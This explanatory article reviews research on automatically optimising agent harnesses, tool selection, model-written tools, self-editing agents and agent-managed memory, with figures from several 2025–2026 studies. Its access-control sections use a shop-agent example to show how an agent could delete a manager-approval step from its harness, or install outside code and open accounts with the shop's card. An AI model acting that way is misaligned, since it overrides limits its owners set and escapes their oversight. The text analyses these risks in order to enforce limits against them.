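The folder is the main difference from earlier optimisers, which gave the model between 100 and 30,000 tokens of feedback at each step, often just scores or summaries. (A token is a word or part of a word.) One evaluation in Meta-Harness can produce 10 million tokens, far more than fits in a context window, so the proposer chooses what to read. In the search for a better coding agent, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round, about 40% of them old code and another 40% traces.

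The log of that search shows how a small change can have effects much later. The first two candidates fixed plausible bugs and also used a new prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below the starting harness. After examining the traces, the proposer wrote that agents were deleting things they needed before finishing the task. It retried the bug fixes with the old prompt and lost only 1.1 points, which supports its diagnosis. Three more changes to the loop and the prompt also lowered the score. In round seven, the proposer left the loop and prompt unchanged and had the harness list the installed languages, package managers and files before the model's first turn. This was the best candidate of the run.

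Each harness in these experiments is a single Python file. The proposer may rewrite the harness's prompts, retrieval of stored material, memory rules and order of steps. The proposer's written instructions specify which files it must not change.

Lee and colleagues score the final harnesses on held-out tasks, and the proposer never sees those results. If it did, it could write code that suits those particular tasks, and the final score would no longer estimate how the harness does on new ones. For the same reason, an engineer at the shop should not tune the agent on last month's complaints and then report its score on those same complaints.

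Meta-Harness can improve an agent's rules for storing and retrieving information within a task, but the harnesses reset their state between tasks, so the search does not tune persistent memory. It could find a better way for the shop's agent to use the details of a long complaint, but it would not test what happens as the agent's notes accumulate over a year.

### What Meta-Harness gained

Lee and colleagues first tried text classification, in which a model receives labelled examples one at a time, stores them and then labels new texts. The tasks were to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. The chosen harness averaged 48.6% on the test sets, compared with 40.9% for ACE, a hand-designed method that builds up context by reflecting on past attempts. The chosen harness also used less extra context,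 11,400 tokens compared with 50,800 for ACE.

The gain was uneven. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% on criminal charges and from 77.8% to 86.8% on diseases, but fell from 16% to 14% on chemistry. ACE was also a fairly easy baseline to beat here, since putting all the examples in the prompt scored 40.8%. On nine other datasets not used in the search, the harness averaged 73.1% and ACE 70.2%. This smaller lead is better evidence of how the harness would perform on a new kind of text.

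The winning harness is a memory rule that an engineer could read and reuse. It lists all the valid labels, shows the most relevant stored example for each, and then shows pairs of similar examples with different labels. Another harness on the frontier has the model guess a label from five stored examples, then retrieves five examples with that label and five with other labels, and asks the model whether to change its guess. It scored 40.1% with about an eighth of the winning harness's context.

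Lee and colleagues tested which information the proposer needs by withholding some of it. With only earlier code and scores, the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding model-written summaries raised that only to 34.9%. With the raw traces, it reached 50.0%. These scores come from the search set, so they measure how well the proposer optimises, not how well its harnesses generalise. The best candidate scored 56.7% on the search set, and the selected harness scored 48.6% on the test set. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but luck also tends to inflate the highest of many scores.

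For mathematics, the search produced a harness that retrieves worked solutions from a library of more than 500,000 problems. The harness sorts each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else, and retrieves examples differently for each. On 200 olympiad-level problems, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Lee and colleagues call all five models held-out, but they had used one of them to choose the harness. That model gained only 3.0 points, so leaving it out would slightly raise the average. The choice of baseline matters more, because the 4.7 points are a gain over no retrieval, and a standard keyword search achieved most of that gain. The discovered harness beat keyword search by 1.3 points.

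The coding result has no held-out test, because Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of long jobs in a command-line environment. They explain that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split and that other teams also tune their agents on it, and they checked the harnesses for text copied from particular tasks. With Opus 4.6, the harness found by the search passed 76.4% of tasks, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built harness it started from, a lead of about one and a half tasks. The top entry passed 81.8%, but they could not reproduce that result. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the search's harness passed 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best hand-built one. These figures show that the search can compete with engineers who tune to the same benchmark, but not that its harness would beat theirs on new work.

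### Cheaper models with adapted harnesses

Yang and colleagues used automatic search to test whether a better harness could let a small, cheap model replace a frontier model on routine office work. Their seven tasks include approving budgets, auditing attendance records, sending stock alerts and writing website tests. Their optimiser can edit the instructions, tools, context management and any sub-agents. It can also add hooks, which are pieces of code that run before or after a tool call and can block it.

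The optimiser picks a harness from a pool and runs it on a batch of training tasks. A frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the full record of the run and a memory of earlier attempts, then edits the harness. If the new version does better on the same batch, the optimiser scores it on separate validation tasks and adds it to the pool if it improves on earlier candidates. Yang and colleagues used 20% of the tasks for training, 20% for validation and 60% for the held-out test.

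Performance improved significantly in 16 of the 21 pairings of a small model with a task. The best small model, Gemma 4 26B, rose from an average of 31.4% to 80.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.7%. An average task cost $0.07 with Gemma and $1.74 with Gemini. The small model caught up with Gemini in seven pairings. However, Gemini ran with a generic harness throughout, so the comparison favours the small models and cannot show how far ahead Gemini would be with a harness of its own.

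In the budget task, Gemma's score rose from 75.0% to 98.3% after the optimiser wrote out the procedure step by step, removed tools and added a hook that blocks the agent from sending the same message twice. In a sensor fault-detection task, the optimiser cut the tools shown to the model from more than 40 to seven. So an optimiser can narrow an agent's tool set as well as widen it, though it mostly changed the wording. Of the harnesses that Yang and colleagues examined, 86% added context, 43% added new tools, and 29% filtered or reshaped existing tools.

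The approach worked best when every case followed much the same procedure. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of different workflows in two of the tasks, accuracy fell from 89.1% with the least varied set to 68.0% with the most varied. Results also depended on the model, and the weakest averaged only 25.0%. Fixes for one small model did not transfer cleanly to another, so a company that changes its small model will probably have to search again.

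Each search cost $20. Yang and colleagues calculate that the savings repay this after 13 runs of the agent on average. That calculation appears to count only one search, but they ran three for each pair and kept the best. Counting all three raises the figure to about 40 runs. Either number is small for a shop that handles hundreds of returns a week.

### HarnessFlow's tree search

HarnessFlow also lets a coding agent rewrite the whole harness, but a separate rule determines which earlier harness to build on next. The candidates form a tree, with each harness branching from the one it modifies. Hong and colleagues adapted the rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. That method divides its effort between promising moves and moves it has barely tried. HARBOR, another recent optimiser, chooses among predefined configurations instead of rewriting the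 harness.

At each step the program takes the five highest-scoring harnesses and draws one at random, with probabilities

$$\pi(i) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(1 + d_i)^{-1}}{\sum_j (1 + d_j)^{-1}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the validation score of harness $i$, and $d_i$ is the number of harnesses built directly on it. The first term favours high scores, and the second favours harnesses that the search has neglected. The temperature $\tau$ (not the trajectory $\tau$ above) sets how much differences in score matter. Hong and colleagues tie it to the noise in the scores, and set $\varepsilon$, the weight on neglected harnesses, to 0.35.

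Suppose there are only two harnesses. One scores 0.70 and has three descendants, the other scores 0.66 and has none, and $\tau$ is 0.04. The program would pick the higher-scoring harness 73% of the time based on score alone, and 20% of the time based on neglect alone. The mixture picks it 54% of the time, so the weaker harness still gets nearly half the attempts.

| | Meta-Harness | Harness adaptation for small models | HarnessFlow |
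|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the changes | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| Where each change starts | Any earlier harness the coding agent chooses | A harness that did best on at least one training task | One of the five best, drawn by score and neglect |
| Size of one search | 40 candidates for classification, 109 for mathematics | $20 | 15 candidates |
| Separate test tasks | Yes, except for coding | Yes | Yes |

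Hong and colleagues tested HarnessFlow on six benchmarks of customer service, app use, coding, online shopping and web research. They reran Meta-Harness with the same starting harnesses, coding agent and number of candidates. With GPT-5.4 mini as the working model, the starting harnesses averaged 58.6% on held-out tasks, Meta-Harness 65.5% and HarnessFlow 69.5%. OpenAI's Codex, the best hand-built general-purpose harness, averaged 64.8%. This is stronger evidence for automatic search than the TerminalBench-2 result, because here both optimisers beat the hand-built harnesses on held-out tasks. However, the search tuned harnesses to each benchmark, and the general-purpose harnesses had no such tuning.

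The lead over Meta-Harness is less certain. It ranges from 0.3 points on web research to 7.2 on customer service. Hong and colleagues calculated their error margins by running each finished harness five times, so the margins do not measure how much the result would change if they repeated the search. Yang and colleagues describe their own optimisation as highly random from run to run. The same caution applies to Hong and colleagues' test of the selection rule, in which the mixture averaged 79.3% on three benchmarks and either term alone averaged about 74%.

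Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* that a capable agent may not need a selection rule like this. Their agent decides what to test, when to go back to an earlier version and when to stop, and it matched or beat specialised optimisers on most of 14 tasks. They used it to improve prompts, programs and training code, not an agent's access to tools, so the two results do not directly conflict.

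Automatic search helps less when the working model is stronger. On three of the benchmarks, HarnessFlow improved on the starting harnesses by 9.4 points with the full GPT-5.4 and by 16.1 points with GPT-5.4 mini. Codex also beat HarnessFlow on the shopping benchmark when both used the full model.

HarnessFlow's harnesses cost an average of $0.23 per task to run, compared with $0.35 for Meta-Harness and $0.40 to $0.56 for the hand-built ones. The web research benchmark costs far more than the others, so it dominates that average. When costs are averaged with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one expensive benchmark, HarnessFlow costs slightly more than Meta-Harness ($0.101 against $0.092).

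These figures exclude the cost of the search, which Hong and colleagues do not report. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the search ran the starting harness and 15 candidates five times each on 100 validation tasks, for a total of 8,000 task runs. The first and final harnesses cost 17 to 18 cents per task. At that rate, the runs would cost roughly $1,400, not counting the coding agent. That would be easy to recover for a company with a busy agent, but perhaps not for a small one.

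Hong and colleagues also point out that their method needs an automatic grader. A program can check whether a software fix passes its tests, but it is much harder to score whether the shop treated an angry customer fairly. The optimiser will target whatever proxy measure the shop chooses.

### Whether the optimiser will grant too much access

The main objection to automatic search is that the optimiser selects whatever raises the score, and the formula for $H^*$ has no penalty for giving the agent more access. Suppose the shop scores candidates by how satisfied customers were in 100 test complaints. One candidate asks a manager before any refund above €50 and scores 80. Another uses a refund tool with no limit and scores 86. The optimiser will choose the second, even if its code is correct and nobody has attacked it.

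Supporters can reply that people decide which candidates the search may consider. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of harnesses that stay within the access people have approved, the goal becomes

$$\max_{H \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,]$$

The harness with the unlimited refund tool is not in $\mathcal{A}$, so its score makes no difference. Hu and colleagues' three-part scheme already allows this kind of hard limit, because the search space determines what the search can find. They also suggest that the evaluation function could include safety, but that protects less than a hard limit if it only subtracts a penalty for risky access. With a penalty of five points, the harness with that tool would still win by 81 to 80.

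Enforcing $\mathcal{A}$ is difficult when the candidates are programs, because a list of approved tools does not restrict a harness whose own code can open a network connection. Lee and colleagues advise stating what is forbidden in the proposer's written instructions, but these have the same weakness as a refund limit written in the shop agent's prompt. Hong and colleagues enforce a limit from outside the harness by running every candidate in a sandbox with no network access except to the language model, so a coding agent can't reach the internet by rewriting the harness. Candidates reach the benchmark's tools through a separate server. The shop could similarly keep the €50 limit in the payment service, where no candidate can edit it, and run the search against a copy of that service so that no test moves real money.

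Even with a firm limit, little in the search favours least privilege. The sensor-data harness lost more than 30 tools because the small model did better with a shorter list. A stronger model that can ignore tools it doesn't need would score the same with or without them, so the optimiser would not be rewarded for removing any. Shortening the list also changes only what the model sees. The agent keeps its access until someone withdraws the permissions behind the removed tools.

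Limits on access also don't prevent careless refunds. A candidate scored only on satisfaction could stay within the rules and still offer €49 to everyone who complains. The engineer could add the cost of refunds to the score, but only after someone notices the problem.

Someone also has to write $\mathcal{A}$, and they face the same problem as someone choosing a fixed set, which is that it's hard to foresee every need. If the limits are tight, the optimiser can't discover that the agent needs a tool for sending a courier, but if they are loose, it may keep access that no task requires. Search works best when people are confident about what an agent must never reach but unsure how best to arrange the remaining tools and memory rules.

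## The case for agents that choose and write their own tools

If a customer reports receiving somebody else's parcel and the shop's agent has no tool for sending a courier to collect it, the agent detects the gap during the conversation. An engineer will learn of it when someone complains or reads the transcript, and an optimiser will detect it only if its search set includes a similar case.

That head start is one reason to let an agent revise its own tools. Another is that some work can't be specified beforehand. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls work more open when the agent has to discover the relevant files, interfaces and rules as it goes. A tool list written in advance suits such work badly because nobody yet knows which tools it should include. In the paper's scheme, permissions still come with the task, so an agent could change its tools without deciding what it may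 access.

A fixed set also wastes effort. Such sets usually consist of small actions, like opening a file or running one search. Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Atomic Actions to Standard Operating Procedures* that agents then have to reinvent the same low-level logic every time a workflow recurs, which requires extra reasoning and causes more failures. In *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent repeated one research task about the software project LangChain. The first run took 32 model calls and 222,203 tokens. Over the next four runs, the agent wrote and refined a procedure, which brought the fifth run down to 7 calls and 35,536 tokens. From the sixth run it used a version saved as code, and the seventh run took 5 calls and 23,014 tokens. Most of the reduction came before there was any code. These figures measure effort on a single task and don't show whether the answers got better.

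How much freedom the agent needs is a separate question. It could choose tools from a catalogue that people compiled, combine permitted calls into larger tools, or write new code, including its own harness.

### Choosing from a catalogue

*MemTool* (Lumer, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) reports that model providers cap the number of tools in one request at between 128 and 512. An agent connected to many services can exceed that limit. The usual solution is to keep the tool descriptions in a searchable catalogue and let the agent fetch the ones it needs.

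Fetching is only half of the job, because the tools pile up over a long conversation unless something removes them. Lumer and colleagues built MemTool to test who should do this. In its autonomous mode, the agent manages the list itself:

1. The agent starts each question with the tools left over from the previous one, plus a search tool and a remove tool.
2. When it lacks something, it calls the search tool with keywords. The harness compares them by meaning with the descriptions in the catalogue and adds the five closest matches to the model's list.
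3. When it no longer needs some tools, it calls the remove tool with their names. The harness takes them off the list, but it never takes off the search and remove tools themselves.
4. If the list grows beyond 128 tools, the harness returns an error and asks the agent to remove some.
5. The agent answers the question, and the list carries over to the next one.

If $V_k$ is the set of tools the model sees at one point and $C$ is the catalogue, each change has the form

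$$V_{k+1} = (V_k \setminus R_k) \cup S_k, \qquad S_k \subseteq C$$

where $R_k$ contains the tools the agent removes and $S_k$ those that its search adds.

In workflow mode, two separate model calls choose the agent's tools before each question. One removes tools that no longer look relevant, and the other searches for new ones. The agent works with the resulting tools and can't search again if they turn out to be wrong. In hybrid mode, a separate model call removes tools and the agent searches for new ones.

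Lumer and colleagues tested each mode on 100 consecutive questions with a catalogue of 5,000 tools. Each question needed about five tool calls. A language model compared the answers with the expected ones and scored task completion from 0 to 1. The removal ratio is the number of tools removed divided by the number added, averaged over rolling windows of three questions. If an agent adds 20 tools in a window and removes 15, its removal ratio for that window is 0.75.

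| Model | Removal ratio, autonomous | Completion, autonomous | Completion, workflow | Completion, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mean of 11 models | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

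On average, the mode made almost no difference to task completion, but the models differed. The first four in the table and Claude Sonnet 4 did best with full control. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3 70B kept adding tools until they reached the limit of 128, within 20 questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better once something else cleared its list. In workflow mode, every model's removal ratio was above 0.90.

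All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and a gap of a few hundredths in one conversation of 100 questions could be luck. Still, the split suggests that the case for full control gets stronger as models improve, which is why Lumer and colleagues expect autonomous mode to replace hybrid mode. Even the better models needed the instructions to state how many tools were on the list. Without that number, agents removed very few.

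An alternative is to shorten the list of tools using records of earlier tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes a method that ranks and prunes a fixed registry this way, without retraining the model.

Search can only return tools from the catalogue $C$, so whoever approves $C$ sets the outer limit on what the agent can use and has to approve every tool in it. Suppose the shop's complaints agent shares a catalogue with the accounts department, and a search for "send money back" returns the tool for paying suppliers. If the harness permits every tool in the catalogue and the agent's login works for that tool, the agent can pay suppliers even though nobody decided it should. A check on each call would prevent this. Without one, the agent is in effect authorised to use the whole catalogue, which can grow whenever an outside server adds a tool.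 Removing a tool from the agent's current set gives less protection than it seems to, because the agent can search for it again.

### Joining permitted calls into one tool

Agents often begin different tasks in the same way. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) looked for this repetition in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates applications such as Gmail and Spotify. After five steps, at least 14.3% of the tasks had followed an equivalent path. The paper's method turns common sequences into "meta-tools", each of which makes several calls in a fixed order without returning to the model between them.

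The Spotify login shows how a sequence in the log becomes a tool:

1. **The log.** To like every song in a user's library, the agent has to log in. It calls `supervisor.show_account_passwords()`, the model reads the result, and the agent then calls `spotify.login(username, password)`.
2. **The graph.** The program lays out all the recorded runs as a graph. Each node stands for the calls an agent has made so far, and each edge leads to its next call.
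3. **Merging.** Different users have different names and numbers, so rules replace these with placeholders. Other rules ignore the order of calls that only read data. On AppWorld this shrank the graph from 2,427 nodes to 249.
4. **Counting.** Each edge now carries a weight, the number of runs that took it. The program starts from the heaviest edge above a chosen threshold and keeps extending the sequence as long as most runs continue the same way.
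5. **The new tool.** The agent receives `spotify_auto_login()`, which makes both calls. The two original tools stay available.

The rule in step 4 extends a sequence from node $y$ to node $z$ only if

$$w(y, z) > \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{y'} w(y, y')$$

where $w$ is the weight of an edge and the sum covers every edge that leaves $y$.

Abuzakuk and colleagues added five login tools for AppWorld. For VisualWebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, they added two tools per site, such as one for searching and one for posting a comment.

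| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Change in model calls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | GPT 5.1 | 69.6% → 73.2% | −11.9% | $31.59 → $26.85 |
| AppWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.3% → 85.7% | −7.6% | $29.63 → $28.39 |
| VisualWebArena | GPT 5.1 | 20.9% → 21.5% | −5.6% | $44.50 → $42.00 |
| VisualWebArena | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% → 29.2% | −10.2% | $272.30 → $244.50 |

Calls and costs fell in all four cases, but the evidence on success is weaker. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute Claude's drop on AppWorld to randomness. That may be right, but the drop is six of 168 tasks, the same size as GPT 5.1's gain, which could also be random. Claude's gain on VisualWebArena is about 38 of 910 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance, although Claude used the new tools in only 16.3% of those tasks. The sequences also came from runs on the same benchmarks, so the reductions in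 calls and costs may be smaller on new work. A weaker open model, GPT-OSS 120B, made more calls with the new tools than without, apparently because it lost track of what it had done and called them again.

Experts wrote the merging rules, because merging two paths safely depends on knowing what each call changes. Abuzakuk and colleagues also let an agent write the rules. In 100 rounds it shrank a graph from 5,432 nodes to 1,163, but it never merged whole paths as a person had. It could also produce thousands of rules, and the researchers suspect that checking these would take more work than doing the analysis by hand. Their results therefore support using larger tools more than they support letting agents design such tools alone. Ding and colleagues give agents more autonomy in EvoSOP, where agents build tools from their own records and then repeatedly merge, evaluate and prune them. They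 report significantly higher success rates and substantially fewer rounds of interaction.

A meta-tool adds no permission if every call inside it still passes its own check, but it can remove a chance to intervene between calls. One of the VisualWebArena tools scrolls to the comment box, types the comment and clicks "post". If the agent takes these steps separately, the draft stays on the page for a step, and the model can reread it or the harness can ask the user before it is posted. A combined write-and-send tool in OWASP's mail assistant would likewise remove the user's chance to check each draft.

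The weights measure how common a sequence is, regardless of what it does. Suppose the agent looks up the order and then searches the returns policy in 80 of the shop's complaints. In 50 of those it then issues a refund, and in the other 30 it arranges a replacement. Because 50 is more than half of 80, the rule would extend the sequence to include the refund. A single call would then look up the order, fetch the policy and pay the customer before the model could read the policy. A €50 limit in the payment service would still apply, but the agent might bypass a manager's approval that the harness attaches to the refund tool's name, because it would now be calling a tool with a different name. The shop could avoid this by ending every sequence before any call the shop can't undo.

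Combining calls can also reduce the exposure of sensitive data. If `spotify_auto_login()` returns only the result of the login, the user's passwords no longer need to enter the agent's context window. But the agent can still retrieve them with the old password tool unless someone removes its access to that tool.

### Saved procedures at Amazon

Amazon uses model-written tools in its warehouses. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms on the loading dock. It follows a written procedure with 19 possible actions and 44 checks, such as whether an error rate has crossed a threshold. The agent used to write new queries for every check, which took more than 100 model turns for the most complex alarms.

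The new system writes a tool for each check in advance. An agent first works through three sample cases on the live data, and the system records the agent's queries and the field names and values it finds. A second model uses the written check and this record to write a function that returns true, false or "no data". The system then tests the function on cases with known answers. If any results are wrong, a model diagnoses the failures and the second model rewrites the function, for up to three rounds.

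Kujanpää and colleagues counted a tool as successful only if it got every held-out case right. Working from the written procedure alone, the tool-making model they deployed succeeded 75.7% of the time. The live record and the repairs raised that to 94.5%. In production, the tools cut the median time per alarm by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, the agent's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. With its tools switched off, one of the agents did about as well as the agent that had never had any, which suggests that the gain came from the tools and not from the different examples the agents with tools had trained on.

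Part of the improvement comes from consistency. The old agent sometimes measured something similar to what the procedure specified, but not the same, or reached the right conclusion but reported it wrongly. A saved function does the same thing every time, so a mistake in it recurs and is easier to find. The system logs the version, inputs and outputs of every call.

The remaining failures support the claim that agents run into the gaps first, but they also show why agents still need human help. Four of the 44 checks accounted for nearly all of these failures. Three had unusual cases, such as missing values, that neither the procedure nor the labelled examples covered, and one had ambiguous wording. After Kujanpää and colleagues added examples and clarified the wording, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 99.9% in a test.

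The Amazon agent's tools report the state of the dock, and choosing an action remains a separate step. Saving the checks as tools therefore gave the agent no new power over the dock and did not make it easier to shut down a robot by mistake. A corrected tool has to pass the held-out cases and a manual review before it goes into use. This is more cautious than letting an agent install whatever it writes, and the Amazon case is the best evidence here that model-written tools work outside a benchmark.

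### Writing new tools and editing the harness

Agents have been writing their own tools for several years. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, wrote small programs for tasks in the game and stored the ones that worked. Alita, from 2025, began with very few tools and built more as it needed them. In more recent systems, the agent can also rewrite the program that runs it.

The theoretical model is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. Nobody can supply such proofs for a working software agent. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI, therefore tests each new version on a benchmark. It changes the agent's code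 but not the underlying language model. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the first version ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, a shell and a file editor. Each agent can produce modified copies of itself, and an archive keeps earlier versions so that later ones can branch from any of them, forming what Ren and colleagues describe as a growing tree of agents.

This resembles HarnessFlow's tree of harnesses, but here the agent being improved also writes the improvements. An agent that gets better at coding may therefore get better at changing itself. This is the most ambitious argument for self-editing, and it depends on coding ability and self-improvement ability going together. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to measure self-improvement ability more directly, by judging a version on its descendants as well as its own score. A version with a mediocre score may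 still be worth keeping if its descendants do well.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed procedure for proposing and applying changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit that procedure too, and extends the approach beyond coding to, in principle, any task a computer can carry out. Live-SWE-agent instead adapts its harness, especially its tools, while it is working on a software problem, so there is no separate round of testing before it uses the changes.

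A recent comparison suggests a modest benefit. *AgentEvolver* (2026) reports results for two versions of an agent on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. Both had the same model, planning support and resource limits, but one also had a tool and a skill for evolving itself. That version solved 600 tasks (82.1%), and the other solved 578 (79.1%). Neither saw its final grades while working. If the two runs were independent and the extra features made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about one time in seven. A task-by-task comparison could show whether the features helped, but the analysis had no task-level results. It also lacked complete cost records.

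Benchmarks may also miss what matters most about agents that make tools. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) notes that standard tests of tool use assume a fixed set of tools, while tests of code generation ask for one-off programs. Neither measures whether an agent can maintain its own tools and find the right one months later. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cautions that higher scores for the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems do not by themselves show that the systems are safe or better at other kinds of work.

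Whether new code expands an agent's access depends on where the limits are enforced. The first Darwin Gödel Machine agent already had a shell, so it could do anything its sandbox allowed. If such an agent writes a tool for viewing part of a file, it saves steps but gains no new access. Likewise, the shop's agent can't write a refund tool that gets past a limit the payment service enforces.

Editing the harness is riskier, because the harness may contain some of the limits. Suppose the shop's harness pauses for a manager's approval whenever a refund exceeds €50, but the payment service accepts any amount. An agent trying to resolve complaints faster could delete the pause and then issue larger refunds with the login it already has, because nothing else prevents them.

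An agent that imports code can gain new access without review. The agent with the stray parcel might find a courier company's software package online, install it and open an account with the shop's card. This would meet a need that the engineer overlooked and that no search of an incomplete catalogue could have met. It would also commit the shop to paying a new supplier, send a customer's address to another company, and run possibly insecure code that nobody at the shop had read. Supporters of self-written tools can answer that the agent should build the connection in a sandbox and ask separately for the account, the spending limit and the network access. The shop would then learn about the gap on the first day and get a working draft of the tool, and a person would still decide whether the agent may book couriers.

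## The case for agents that manage their own memory

Supporters of agent-managed memory want the agent to decide what to store, how to organise it and when to read it. For example, once a manager approves the courier tool, the shop's agent still has to learn how to use it well. After a few collections, it may find that drivers refuse parcels without a printed label. If it stores that lesson, the next customer gets the label in the first message.

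The main argument for agents that manage their own memory is that they can learn without anyone retraining the model. Retraining needs computing power and many examples, and it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while it learns new ones. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists the advantages of storing what the agent learns as text: people can read it, developers can deploy it quickly and combine it with other text, and the model keeps its abilities because its parameters never change. Ren and colleagues likewise say that changes to the system around the model are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model itself, although they think retraining produces more stable long-term learning.

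People can also edit memory that is stored as text. If the courier stops asking for labels, someone at the shop can delete that requirement from the agent's notes, but there is no simple way to delete one fact from a model's parameters. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, suggest editing the text to remove outdated or incorrect information, or personal data that the law requires a company to erase.

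These advantages would also hold if engineers wrote the notes. The argument for letting the agent write them is that different tasks need different memories. In *SelfMem*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that most memory systems fix in advance how to store, summarise and retrieve information. A rule that shortens every conversation to 50 words might keep a customer's dislike of phone calls but lose the date a parcel went missing, whereas an agent that has read the conversation can keep that date.

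### Writing, organising, retrieving and pruning

The agent first has to choose what to save. If it saves too little, it repeats old mistakes. If it saves everything, it has to work out later what went wrong while also solving a new problem. Er, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *MemToolAgent* that agents learned little from raw records of failed attempts. In their system, each memory entry holds the user's request, the agent's tool calls and whether the attempt succeeded. After a failure, a separate model call adds a critique. In one example, a user wanted a chart only if visits had exceeded 21. The agent correctly found a peak of 19 but drew the chart anyway, and the critique was that it had ignored the user's condition.

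The critiques made a large difference on NESTFUL, a benchmark in which the output of one tool call feeds the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 51.2% of tasks correctly with no memory, 54.8% with a memory but no critiques, and 70.2% with both. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, memory raised accuracy from 57.6% to 85.1%, but Er and colleagues ensured that the memory held an example built from the same template as every test task. They also ran each experiment only once.

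The next choice is whether to organise the notes as one document, a list of separate entries, or notes that link to each other. Text memory protects the model from catastrophic forgetting, but if a model rewrites a single document after every task, one careless edit can erase what the agent learned from earlier tasks. Zhang and colleagues observed this on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated applications. After 60 steps the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent scored 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the document to 122 tokens, and the score dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no such document.

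For each new task, the agent has to retrieve enough entries to include the relevant one without having to read through many irrelevant ones. In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of past cases that a research agent could see. Its average F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, was 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32, so most of the gain came from the first case. Er and colleagues let the number vary with each request. Their program ranks the entries by similarity to the request and cuts the list where similarity drops sharply.

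Pruning keeps the memory store usable. If the agent never deletes anything, searching the store can eventually take more computation than the results justify, a problem that case-based reasoning researchers have called the swamping problem since the 1990s. Deleting by age is simple, and one system that Zhou and colleagues describe lets old, little-used memories fade. But the shop might need its notes on a lamp with faulty wiring only once in two years, and if a schedule had deleted them, the agent would treat a safety recall as an ordinary return.

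### ACE and the written playbook

ACE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, avoids the collapse by never asking a model to rewrite the whole document. It keeps a playbook of short entries, each with an identifier and two counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. The same language model plays three roles:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries helped or misled it.
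2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and works out what to learn from it, in several rounds if necessary.
3. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or corrected entries.
4. Ordinary code, with no language model, adds the new entries and updates the counters. It also removes entries that closely match others in meaning, either after each update or only when the playbook outgrows the context window.

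In the shop, the Generator might offer a refund for a missing item that was in a second parcel due the next day. The Reflector would trace the mistake to a missing check, and the Curator would add "look for a second tracking number before refunding missing items" to the playbook, leaving the rest unchanged.

On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without ACE and 59.4% after ACE had built a playbook from training tasks with known answers. GEPA, a method that optimises the agent's prompt, reached 46.4%. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the answers and let the Reflector see only what happened when the agent's code ran, ACE still reached 57.2%. The playbook's separate entries seem to matter more than the Reflector or repeated passes through the training tasks, because a version with no Reflector and only one pass reached 55.1%.

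ACE can also learn while it works through the test tasks, updating the playbook after each one. It averaged 56.1% this way, or 59.5% when it started with a playbook built from the training tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites its memory, averaged 51.9%.

The AppWorld agent usually finds out whether its code worked. On FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial reports, the agent gets no comparable signal when a label is wrong. ACE raised accuracy there from 70.7% to 78.3% when it had the correct answers for the training examples. When it learned as it went, without any answers, it lowered accuracy to 67.3%. The shop's agent would have a similar problem, because a customer might thank it for a refund that wasn't owed, and it could record a bad habit as a success.

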